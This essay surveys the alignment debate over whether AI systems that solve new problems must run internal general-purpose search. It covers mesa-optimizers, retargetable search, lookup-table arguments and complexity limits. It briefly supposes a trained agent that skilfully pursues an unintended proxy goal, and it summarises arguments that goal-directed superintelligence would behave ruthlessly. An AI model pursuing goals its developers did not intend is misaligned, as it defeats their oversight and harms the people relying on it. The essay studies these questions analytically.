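# Does solving new problems require internal general-purpose search?

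## The claim and the background it needs

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, argue that a system able to solve new problems must run a general-purpose search internally. For example, one program might store a list of turns (left, left, right and so on) that leads through one particular maze. Another might store a procedure for finding a path through any maze: try a corridor, note where it leads, back up at a dead end, stop at the exit. Both get through the first maze, but if one wall moves, the list may fail while the procedure still works. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and point out that, for a long enough maze, the list also takes more space to write down than the procedure.

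The claim is about systems that can solve many kinds of problems, not just mazes. Alignment researchers care about it because a general search process will find good plans for whatever goal it is applied to, including one its developers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to reach red things instead of doors, and in a maze with blue doors it would then navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

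### Training, heuristics and search

The systems discussed here are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly running it on examples, scoring its outputs, and having an algorithm slightly adjust each parameter in the direction that improves the score. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. A system's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, and two systems can have the same policy but compute it in quite different ways. A system generalizes when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data.

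A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of a situation straight to an answer, or part of one, without comparing alternatives. A chess player who castles early out of habit is using a heuristic. Heuristics are enough for some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training on those tasks wouldn't favor anything more elaborate. Search, in the narrow sense, means generating several candidate answers or plans, evaluating them, and returning a good one.

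A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route across a map. It keeps a list of partial routes and gives each a score

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the distance covered so far and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left, often the straight line to the destination. At each step it extends the partial route with the lowest score, and it stops when the lowest-scoring route is one that has arrived. Since no road is shorter than a straight line, the estimate never overshoots, and this guarantees that the route A* returns is the shortest. On a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle it would extend routes toward Sacramento and spend little effort on roads into Arizona.

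Monte Carlo tree search suits games, where an opponent also moves. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, it follows a path of moves that have scored well or that it has seldom tried, then adds a new position at the end. It estimates who is winning in that position, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using a trained network, and updates the score of every move on the path. After thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has tried most. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined this kind of tree search with learned heuristics.

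In those game programs, people wrote the search by hand and attached it to a network, whereas the claim is about search that a network learns in training. Such search is limited because one run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, has the same fixed number of sequential steps for hard inputs as for easy ones. Language models can get around this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and reading it back as input, since each extra word adds another forward pass.

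### The argument in six steps

The claim fits in a sentence. In *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, an update on an experiment with an agent trained by rewards, the author expects agents that behave competently in complex, diverse environments to need solutions to novel problems, and expects that as a result "they will internally implement general-purpose search". Written out in full, the reasoning goes:

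1. A rich world keeps presenting a system with situations it has never met.
2. Stored responses cannot cover those situations.
3. So the system has to work out its answer at runtime, that is, while it is in use.
4. Working out an answer is search.
5. The search has to be general-purpose, because the problems differ too much for each to have its own procedure.
6. Training will find such a search.

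Different people have argued for different parts of this. Thane Ruthenis gave the first three steps in a comment on an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). Ruthenis wrote that agents in the real world often have to solve problems in circumstances they have never faced, so they could not have memorized even a nearly correct response. When failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. Ruthenis suspected that human intelligence arose from a stronger version of the same pressure, in which whole environments were new, not just single tasks. Wentworth replied that this was an important point his essay had missed.

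Wentworth gives his own argument for step 5. A good way to plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is to first plan a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same type. A procedure can call itself on such subproblems if it accepts any start and destination, but not if it is hard-wired to end in Seattle. So if breaking problems into subproblems is useful nearly everywhere, then a search that can take a new goal as input (a retargetable search) is too. For step 6, he relies mainly on compactness, the idea that training favors policies that can be specified with few parameters.

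Step 4 has received the least argument. Wentworth uses "search" to mean roughly any process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it, and in that sense the step is close to true by definition. If "search" instead means comparing candidates, the step is a substantial claim about mechanism.

### How strong is "requires"?

The conclusion is false as a claim about logic. A table could list the right move for every position in chess, and a program that only looked up entries would play perfectly without comparing moves. The table would need more than $10^{40}$ rows, so nobody will ever build it, but a counterexample to a logical claim only has to be possible. Defenders of the claim generally don't dispute this. In *context dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between Jeremy Gillen and mattmacdermott, MacDermott describes a research system with broad knowledge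 that plans over only part of what it knows. Gillen thinks such a system is very unlikely, but says he is not calling it logically impossible.

A more serious claim is that search is necessary given limited memory and compute. On this view, among systems that fit in a real computer and answer in reasonable time, only those that search do well on new problems. Hubinger and colleagues write that a plain network trained to play chess well would "plausibly" have to learn something like a tree search, and a footnote adds the condition "reasonable computational constraints". To refute the claim, a critic has to produce a system of feasible size that does equally well with heuristics alone. The level of performance matters, because a network that reaches strong amateur chess without search refutes the claim for amateur play but not for world-champion play.

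The weakest version of the claim is only that training tends to produce a program that searches, out of the many that fit the same training data. It doesn't require search to be necessary. Whether this version is true depends on the training method as much as on the world, and checking it means looking inside trained networks.

The difference affects step 6. If any system of feasible size needs search to solve new problems, step 6 needs little separate defense, because a training run that produces a capable system must have produced one that searches. If training only favors search, equally capable systems without it may exist, and another training method might produce them.

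### From Newell and Simon to the present defenders

The idea is older than today's neural networks. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed it as the heuristic search hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They held that a symbol system, a machine that stores and rewrites structures of symbols, solves problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. They reasoned that a machine that can take only so many steps cannot generate every possible solution, so it has to choose well what to generate next. They presented the hypothesis as a generalization from twenty years of building programs and studying human problem-solvers, and said they had no formal derivation of it.

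Newell and Simon gave stored knowledge a large role. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program can subtract CX, subtract B and divide by A − C, and each step leads straight toward the answer. They still counted this as search, with a tree that has only one branch at each point. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Newell and Simon traced much of a master's skill to about 50,000 board patterns that the master recognizes, each with a suitable move or plan attached. In their view, a system that knows enough goes directly to its goal, and it searches heavily when its knowledge runs out. So they already allowed, in the first general statement of the hypothesis, that recognition could account for much of problem solving. Critics of the modern claim stress this point most.

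The programs that Newell and Simon had in mind searched because someone had written them to. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a searching system that nobody had designed. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally. Behavior alone cannot settle whether a system is a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, for example, but only the cap's designer did any searching. Their two main reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers are that search adapts to each new instance of a varied task, for which they give a toy formula, and that a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of responses. They hedged both reasons, and thought that for many models of their day training would more likely produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They expected mesa-optimization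 mainly in more advanced systems.

Three years later Wentworth moved the discussion from board games to office work. His example is Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice, settling neighbors' complaints at a party, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Benito did most of these things only once, and decently. Wentworth concluded that people have some general ability to take in a problem and return a plan.

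Wentworth was also answering readers who pictured search as inventing whole plans at random and throwing out the bad ones, and who reasonably doubted that training would favor anything so wasteful. But someone with a full calendar who is planning a grocery trip first looks for a free hour, ignoring everything else, and then picks a shop near where they will be at that time. Wentworth calls this method problem relaxation. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easy problem that remains, and uses its solution to guide work on the full one. The straight-line estimate in A* comes from the same method, since a straight line is the shortest path through a maze if you ignore the walls. Because heuristics are specialized, a general search would seem to need a new set for every task, and relaxation gives it a way to produce them. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent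 (the usual training algorithm) does not select for inner search, wrote that the essay had moved him substantially toward expecting it, although he still rejected the compactness argument.

The list of jobs is better evidence that Benito can solve new problems than that he does so by internal general-purpose search. Finding beds for 13 people in two days was new as a whole, but he already had decades of practice at its parts, such as telephoning landlords and comparing prices.

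Gillen and mattmacdermott argued over this gap after OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length in a chain of thought. Gillen places algorithms on a spectrum from programs that repeat a memorized sequence of actions to programs that choose every action on the spot by reasoning backward from a desired outcome. He argues that researchers must repeatedly notice missing knowledge, get it, and plan with it, and that a system that has done this in thousands of contexts will have learned to do it in general. MacDermott thinks that systems become more capable by storing more and more useful computation, so that memorized habits "more effectively combine together into consequentialist behavior", with no increase in internal search. Gillen answers that if the pieces add up to robust planning, one should treat the whole as a planning algorithm. That may be right, but he is classifying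 the system by what it does, while MacDermott was asking what happens inside it.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, defended a similar claim. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that in a "sufficiently large and surprising world" long and complex tasks require general skill at anticipating and adapting to obstacles, as well as a disposition to keep going. It concludes that goal-oriented behavior is "very close to necessary" for an AI that surpasses humans across the board. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans at once when an opponent blocks them. Stockfish searches because its programmers built it to. But MIRI defines goal-oriented behavior by its effects, as persistently changing the world toward a specific long-term outcome, and does not separately argue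 that anything that behaves this way must search. MIRI's argument therefore supports steps 1 to 3 and step 5 better than step 4.

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the most explicit recent defense of the claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). An AI that founds and runs a company for years, or invents a new branch of science, cannot be picking its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates what skilled humans would do, or it has desires about the future and is "running some search process" to find actions that fulfil them. He argues that imitation cannot take a system far beyond its human-made training data, so a system that goes far beyond that data must search.

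A commenter objected that humans invent things, so a good enough imitator of humans would too. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating what a person knows before or after a month of study, but bad at imitating the learning in between. He also wrote, in February 2026, that if language models ever got far beyond human data, it would be because someone had modified them to draw on the full power of goal-directed search. This makes his position hard to test by results alone, since he would attribute any sufficiently impressive success to search. Evidence against it would have to show how the system reached its answers.

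None of these writers offers a proof. The nearest formal result is about world models, which are internal representations that predict what will follow from each available action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

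## What counts as general-purpose search

Whether working out an answer counts as search (step 4 of the argument) depends on the definition of search, and researchers have used at least three.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that looks through options for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They apply this definition to both trained models and ordinary algorithms. An image classifier makes few errors because its developers trained it to, but in general it doesn't look through options for one that meets an objective. The gradient descent run that trained the classifier does qualify, since it moves through possible parameter settings and has a formula for scoring them. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that push coherently toward an unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to do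 that, but said in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by its sensors and cannot undo a bad turn. It may contain a simple model of where its target is going and calculate its course by formula. Because it never compares options, it has no goal under the 2019 definition, even though it pursues its target effectively.

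A chess program is both a controller and a search process. Every move counts in the real game, and the program chooses each one by examining many imagined moves. Demski thinks the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. He also sees control inside search, because each evaluation takes computing time and a good search has to choose well what to evaluate next. As evaluations take longer, the process can do fewer of them, until it has to produce a single option and make it a good one. There is therefore no obvious point at which a well-informed search becomes a heuristic.

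Vendrov adopted Demski's notion of selection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His central examples are A* and gradient descent, and his central counterexample is a thermostat. In the comments, he considered a network that runs five steps of gradient descent before it acts. He wouldn't call it very search-like, because whatever set up the starting point and the error signal had already done nearly all the work of finding an action.

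Wentworth defines general-purpose search broadly, as a process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. An observer evaluates consequences to tell whether the process works, but the process itself may do very little of this evaluation. He points out that even A* works on partial routes instead of comparing many complete ones.

### Objections to the broad definition

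The usual objection to Wentworth's definition is that it is too broad. In the comments on Vendrov's essay, one reader thought the definition covered lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. A defender replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out any ordinary lookup table, but not an impossibly large one that covers a wide class of problems.

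Vendrov's own counterexample was Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until each equation has a single unknown left. The method reaches the solution without trying out any values, so he found it strange to call it search. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut made a similar point about fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix. He classes matrix inversion as a powerful heuristic and would reserve "search" for algorithms that evaluate proposals.

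A system can meet Sourbut's requirement while considering only one proposal. Someone who needs to fit a line notices what kind of problem it is, remembers the matrix method, thinks "yes, this will work", and applies it. Sourbut counts this as search because the same person would have rejected the method and looked for another if there had been too many dimensions for the inversion to be practical. On this view, an experimenter who wants to detect search has to find a problem where the system's first idea is bad and see whether the system drops it. Counting the options it considers on an easy problem isn't enough.

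Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested calling Wentworth's process "general-purpose planning" because "search" brings to mind A* and tree search, though he then worried that "planning" also had unwanted associations. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of those algorithms because they don't work by random guessing, and he expects human search to differ from guessing in similar ways. Turner answered that he was again confused about the essay's argument.

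Leon Lang asked whether a search that avoids going through candidates one by one still relies on a lower-level process that does. For example, a shopper who looks up which stores are open doesn't consider the closed ones, but the computer that answers the query has to go through a database of all of them. Wentworth agreed that trying out candidates is fine once a problem is small. If a plan involves ten choices with ten options each, and only one combination works, trying whole plans could take ten billion attempts. If the planner can settle each choice separately, a hundred are enough. Wentworth thinks good search consists mostly of breaking problems up this way. If he is right, a broad search will often contain many small, narrow ones, but his definition doesn't guarantee it.

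### Seven test cases

The definitions agree about some familiar processes and disagree about others.

| Case | Scores candidates against an objective it represents | Evaluates many candidates before returning one | Takes problems from a wide class and returns plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | Only if it covers a wide class |
| Thermostat | No: it stores a target but compares no options | No | No: it has one narrow kind of problem |
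| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | No | Yes, if linear equations count as a wide class |
| Image classifier | Generally no | No, on the usual reading | No: it answers one fixed question |
| A* | Yes | Yes | Yes, for routes |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes, if it runs for many steps | Yes, for any objective with usable gradients |
| Person planning a grocery trip | Probably | Barely | Yes |

The image classifier is not a clear-cut case, because someone reading the middle definition literally could call its labels candidates. Its last layer gives every possible label a score, and the program reports the label with the highest score. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, notes that a classifier also narrows a huge range of possible images, layer by layer, down to one label. From the outside, this resembles what optimizers do, but it doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization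 that worries alignment researchers.

The definitions differ most on the shopper. Wentworth based his on people like this. Vendrov called human reasoning "not very search-like", estimating that human problem-solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, while A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions. Hubinger and colleagues believe that human brains run goal-directed optimization algorithms, but whether this trip involves one depends on whether free hours in a calendar count as candidates. If humans barely search, they would be an odd best example for a theory of why capable systems must search.

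The broad definition makes the whole claim, not only step 4, nearly true by definition. The claim then needs no argument about rich worlds, and researchers learn little from it about what to look for in a network. Wentworth also expects the system to contain a reusable module that accepts an explicit objective, but that is a further claim about structure and needs its own support.

On the narrow definition of search, the claim could be false. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, combines a tree search with a network that suggests moves and has learned to imitate the results of the tree search. In a discussion of Vendrov's essay, one commenter said that the network on its own definitely performs search, while Vendrov expected that it doesn't. Neither disputed how well the network plays, and the commenter soon suspected that they were using different definitions. The commenter also doubted that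 it would matter much for alignment if networks never learned search in the narrow sense. That is reasonable if the danger is that a network finds effective plans for the wrong goal, by whatever means. But someone who takes this position can't then assume that the network will behave like A* or a tree search in other respects.

### Retargetability as a test

A system is retargetable if it can pursue a different goal when only the goal specification it is given changes. This is a weaker requirement than narrow search, since the system needn't compare candidates. It also makes the broad definition more concrete by treating the goal as a separate input that an experimenter can change. *Searching for Search* explains that an algorithm that serves many goals can't have one goal built into it, so some separable part must supply the target. In Monte Carlo tree search, that part is the function that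 evaluates positions, and in A* it is the location of the destination.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed that developers align an AI by finding its internal concept of whatever they want it to aim for, finding its search process, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. The same operation could serve as an experiment. A researcher changes the part of a navigating network that seems to hold its destination, setting it to a place the network never trained on as a destination, and watches where it goes. A network that plans routes should take a sensible path there, while one with a separate habit for each destination should fail. The destination has to be new because a system with a hundred separate routines and a switch between them would pass the test for any of its hundred goals.

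Being retargetable does not show that a system does search in the narrow sense. Turning a thermostat's dial makes it hold a different temperature, and Gauss-Jordan elimination accepts any set of linear equations. The important factors are the range of goals a system can take on and how well it pursues them.

A failed attempt to retarget a network is also hard to interpret. *Searching for Search* describes training a small model, called a probe, to read a concept such as "king safety" from the activity inside a chess network. The probe may instead detect the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. It can also miss a goal that the network stores in another format. Because a network's concepts depend on one another, changing one can damage the rest, so the failure may only show that the edit was clumsy.

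Even some systems that clearly use search are hard to retarget. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal imagined giving Stockfish the new goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its tree search would still work. But the search is fast because of heuristics that estimate who is winning, which is irrelevant to the new goal, and someone would probably have to recompute its whole table of solved endgames. The commenter expected training to favor such specialized heuristics because they make a system much faster at its usual task.

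Wentworth answers that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, and that problem relaxation can generate new ones. For example, picking a free hour first works for planning a meeting, a vacation or a trip to the movies as well as for buying groceries. The claim that heuristics carry over between goals fits everyday planning better than chess, where the only goal is usually to win. So it makes sense to treat retargetability as a matter of degree, measured by how much performance a system loses when its goal changes.

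Wentworth and another commenter also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult human. The commenter doubted it, even given full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people take on new jobs all the time, although the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He accepted that most people seldom use their search process and mostly operate "out of cache", meaning from stored answers. If so, a system can have a retargetable search without using it for most of what it does.

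### How general is "general-purpose"?

Wentworth requires a general-purpose search to handle a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. It doesn't have to solve every problem, which he notes would be NP-hard.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking one group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But there are far too many groups to try, and nobody knows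 a method significantly faster than trying them all.

Whether fast methods exist for such problems is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, said in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was 96% confident they don't. Even if he is right, NP-hard problems need not take exponential time. Many theorists had assumed that 3-SAT does, the problem of whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this assumption with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every positive constant $c$. OpenAI refuted it too, but its algorithm has no practical use. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input that fits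 in a computer's memory.

Settling for a good answer instead of the best one doesn't always make a problem easier. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique provides.

These results are weaker evidence about trained systems than they may seem, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem as its size grows without limit. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while existing solvers and neural networks work fine on the problems people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that we are running out of real-world problems that still need a fast method for all of NP. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every friendship puzzle,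 whether it uses search or heuristics. So NP-hardness doesn't show that search must replace heuristics, and it doesn't rule out a search that works well on realistic problems. Trying every candidate is extremely general, since it needs only a way to check answers and would solve any problem in NP given unlimited time, but it is almost always too slow to be useful.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, set a different kind of limit. They cover methods that look for a good point in a finite set and learn about the points only by evaluating them one at a time, never the same one twice. Let $f$ be the function that gives each point its value, and let $d_m$ be the list of values that a method has seen after $m$ evaluations. Then for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

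$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible function. Averaged over all functions, no method finds good values sooner than any other, and picking points at random does just as well.

A small case shows why. Suppose there are three points, each worth 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. Whichever point a method tries first is worth 1 in four of the eight. In the other four, the method has to try a second point, and either remaining point is worth 1 in two of them. So every method finds a 1 within two tries in exactly six of the eight functions. A cleverer method does no better, because when all functions count equally, the values seen so far carry no information about the rest.

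But almost all of these functions have no pattern. Among functions that give each point a 0 or a 1, fewer than one in a thousand have a description at least eleven bits shorter than a complete list of their values. Real problems do have patterns. A* works on road maps because distances on a map follow the rules of geometry, so the theorem doesn't prevent one search method from doing well on road trips, or even on all the tasks in an office. It does imply that such a method must exploit regularities in its environment and do worse than average on other functions. The same is true of a learned heuristic for choosing which point to evaluate. The theorem doesn't cover methods that work from a description of the problem, such as Gauss-Jordan elimination, which works from the equations themselves.

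Step 5 of the argument therefore needs to state which class of environments it covers. A network could plan a route to any destination on any road map and still be unable to help with a neighbor's noise complaint. Its search would be general-purpose for navigation but not for the sort of work that Benito does. Evidence from mazes or chess supports only the narrower claim that a network's search is general within that kind of environment.

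## Why stored answers cannot cover new situations

The first three steps of the argument lead to the conclusion that a system in a world full of new situations has to work out its answers at runtime. They rest mostly on the fact that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, so a table with one row per situation soon becomes too big to build.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagined a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation purely by lookup. A team of programmers first lists every hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each reply, the machine narrows the list to conversations that match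 so far and picks again in the same way, until the hour is up. Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark in advance.

He also considered how long the list would be. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose that only $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

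$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. A better layout helps a little. The programmers can choose one reply to each thing the judge might type, and then the judge's remarks alone determine where the conversation has got to. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, that leaves $10^{750}$ entries. But judges don't have to make sense. Commenting online as NedBlock (2010), Block stressed that the programmers must provide a response to every sequence of letters and spaces that a judge could type. If a remark can be up to 500 characters long, the opening remark alone has more than $10^{715}$ possibilities.

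Block's machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replied that the table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program. Someone with a working computer model of a mind could generate the table from it automatically, and that process would have computed the answers before the conversation started.

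The claim that feasible systems need search depends on the size of the table. Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes the same count for a much simpler task, adding up twenty ten-digit numbers. He imagines a person who can't add but has a book with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The person follows the numbers to the right entry and copies out the sum.

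This book, which Levesque calls Book A, needs $10^{200}$ entries. He puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, though the usual estimate is closer to $10^{80}$. Since the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum, the person could sort them first and use a book without the duplicates, but this would shrink the book by a factor of at most $20!$, or about $10^{18}$. Storing only some of the answers doesn't help either. Levesque thought $10^{20}$ entries was about the limit of what anyone could build at the time, and the chance of finding a random list in a book of that size is $10^{-180}$.

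### What the count leaves standing

There are too many lists to store an answer for each, but a reader can still add any of them by following a procedure. Levesque also describes Book B, a pamphlet-sized book with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for using it. The reader goes down the rightmost column, adding each digit to a running total, then writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Each of the 200 digits takes three lookups, so the reader can add any of the $10^{200}$ lists with 100 stored sums and 600 lookups.

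Almost none of those lists has ever been written down, so the reader is nearly always solving a new problem at runtime. Addition is not search in the narrow sense, because the reader never comes up with two candidate sums and compares them. It could count as search in the broad sense if sums are a wide enough class of problems. Levesque concludes that when a table would be too large, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, manipulate the pieces and put the answer together. That supports step 3, but step 4 needs a further premise.

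Levesque's example also shows that step 3 is a matter of degree, since the readers of Book B and Book C both combine stored answers with work at runtime. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Its reader gets through the list in far fewer steps than Book B's reader, but the device needs $10^{20}$ entries.

Block also suggested a machine that mixed a fairly small number of stored conversations with some tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block believed that tricks for saving memory could only postpone the combinatorial explosion. That seems right for tricks that each cover a limited set of cases. But the carrying rule in Book B avoids the explosion, because with small changes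 it works however many numbers there are and however long they are.

Whether such a rule exists depends on how the parts of a situation combine. Suppose a system has to estimate the price of a house from ten features, such as its district, age and size, and each feature has ten possible values. There are $10^{10}$ combinations. If each feature contributes separately, the price is

$$v(x_1, \dots, x_{10}) = w_1(x_1) + w_2(x_2) + \dots + w_{10}(x_{10}),$$

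where $w_i(x_i)$ is the amount that feature $i$ adds when its value is $x_i$. Ten features with ten values each require 100 stored numbers, and a learner could work them out from as few as 91 well-chosen houses. It could then price the other ten billion or so without having seen them. Features might also interact in pairs, for example if a garden adds more in the city than in the country. A table for each of the 45 pairs would take 4,500 numbers, which is still tiny.

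At the other extreme, the answer might depend on the whole combination without any pattern, so that changing one feature changes the answer unpredictably. Then nothing much shorter than the full table can store the answers. If the answers are just yes or no, the table takes up 1.25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Learning the table is harder, because a learner that has seen nine billion of the combinations can still do no better than chance on the remaining billion. With twenty features there would be $10^{20}$ combinations, and storage would be a serious problem as well.

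Search doesn't help with the patternless case either. To search, a system needs a way to evaluate candidates. No short program can do that here, because the program plus a search procedure would be a short description of all the answers, and patternless answers have no short description. Hubinger and colleagues accept a version of this point when they write that a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit from compression.

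So search is most useful between these extremes, when a short rule determines which answers are right but no short calculation finds them directly. The counting argument doesn't show that real problems are like this, so getting from "no table is big enough" to "the system must search" requires a separate argument.

### The hash game

Stored answers certainly seem unable to cover some problems. In a 2019 comment on an online version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah claimed that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance. Another commenter replied with a game based on SHA-256, a standard function that turns any string of characters into a 256-bit string called its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter scrambles the result completely.

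Two players start with an empty string and take turns. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to the end of the string, then replaces the string with the hash of the result. After ten turns, player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1, and otherwise player 2 wins.

A program can play this perfectly by searching. There are two possible strings after the first turn, four after the second, and 1,024 after the tenth, so computing them all takes

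$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024 = 2046$$

hashes. The program then works backward from the endings, marking at each position whether the player to move has a letter that leads to a win. A laptop can do this in well under a second. But nobody knows a heuristic that helps, because the intermediate strings look random and give no sign of who is ahead. In chess, a player who is a queen up is probably winning, and the hash game has nothing comparable.

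Stored answers do work for the game as described, however. It always starts from the empty string, so the possible positions are the same every time, and whichever player can force a win needs to memorize at most 62 moves. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which makes memorizing hopeless if the string is long. In this version, someone who picks letters by habit wins about half the time. Someone who computes where a sequence of letters leads, and tries another if the first bit is 0, needs about two sequences on average to find a winning one, so even a very small amount of search beats every known heuristic.

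Shah agreed that his claim failed for this game. He said he had meant it for "realistic" tasks, which he didn't yet know how to define. A third participant suggested that machine learning might be a realistic task that is hard to do without search. Shah replied that humans learn reasonably well and don't search, "depending on how loose you are with your definition". He thought the same was true of systems trained to learn.

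Without a definition of "realistic", Shah's claim is hard to refute, because he could dismiss any counterexample as unrealistic. The people he was arguing with have the same problem, because they need real tasks to resemble the hash game closely enough that heuristics stop working. A game designed to have no useful patterns can't show that real tasks resemble it. Finding housing for 13 people in two days has many useful patterns, such as that large houses sleep more people and that landlords with empty rooms are more likely to say yes. Recovering a randomly generated password from its hash is also a real task, but it has almost no useful patterns. Most work probably falls between the two, and may contain a few hard subproblems among many easy ones.

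The participant who had brought up machine learning later explained that the comment came partly from watching their daughter play logic puzzles. When she started a new game, she used a lot of random trial and error, backing up whenever she got stuck. Every level was new to her, but as she built up intuition she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as a level began. When the puzzles got harder or changed in ways her intuitions didn't cover, she returned to trial and error.

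### What "new" can mean

Levesque's adding task helps separate four meanings of "new situation." In the table, Book A is a version small enough to build and contains only some of the lists.

| What is new | Example | Book A (stored lists) | Book B (digit sums and carrying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | A familiar list in unfamiliar handwriting | Works if the reader can make out the digits | Works if the reader can make out the digits |
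| The combination of known parts | A list that nobody has written before | Almost always has no entry | Works |
| A part | A new symbol that stands for ten | Has no entry | Fails until someone adds the symbol to the table |
| The rules | Arithmetic in base eight, where 5 + 3 is written 10 | Gives wrong answers | Gives wrong answers until someone replaces the table |

The count of $10^{200}$ lists concerns new combinations, which Book B handles easily. A new symbol is harder because neither book gives its value, and comparing candidate answers wouldn't help until the reader had learned that value. If the rules change, the reader may not even notice that anything is wrong, since every lookup still returns a number.

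Writers on search often don't specify which of these they have in mind. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to do well in environments so diverse that most instances of the task are "completely novel". They concede in a footnote that the number of different instances is somewhat vague, because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. One environment might keep the same broad features and randomize all the details. Another might have two categories of instance, with little variety within each. They say it is unclear which has more instances. A heuristic that ignores the details could cover the whole first environment, even though no instance ever repeats.

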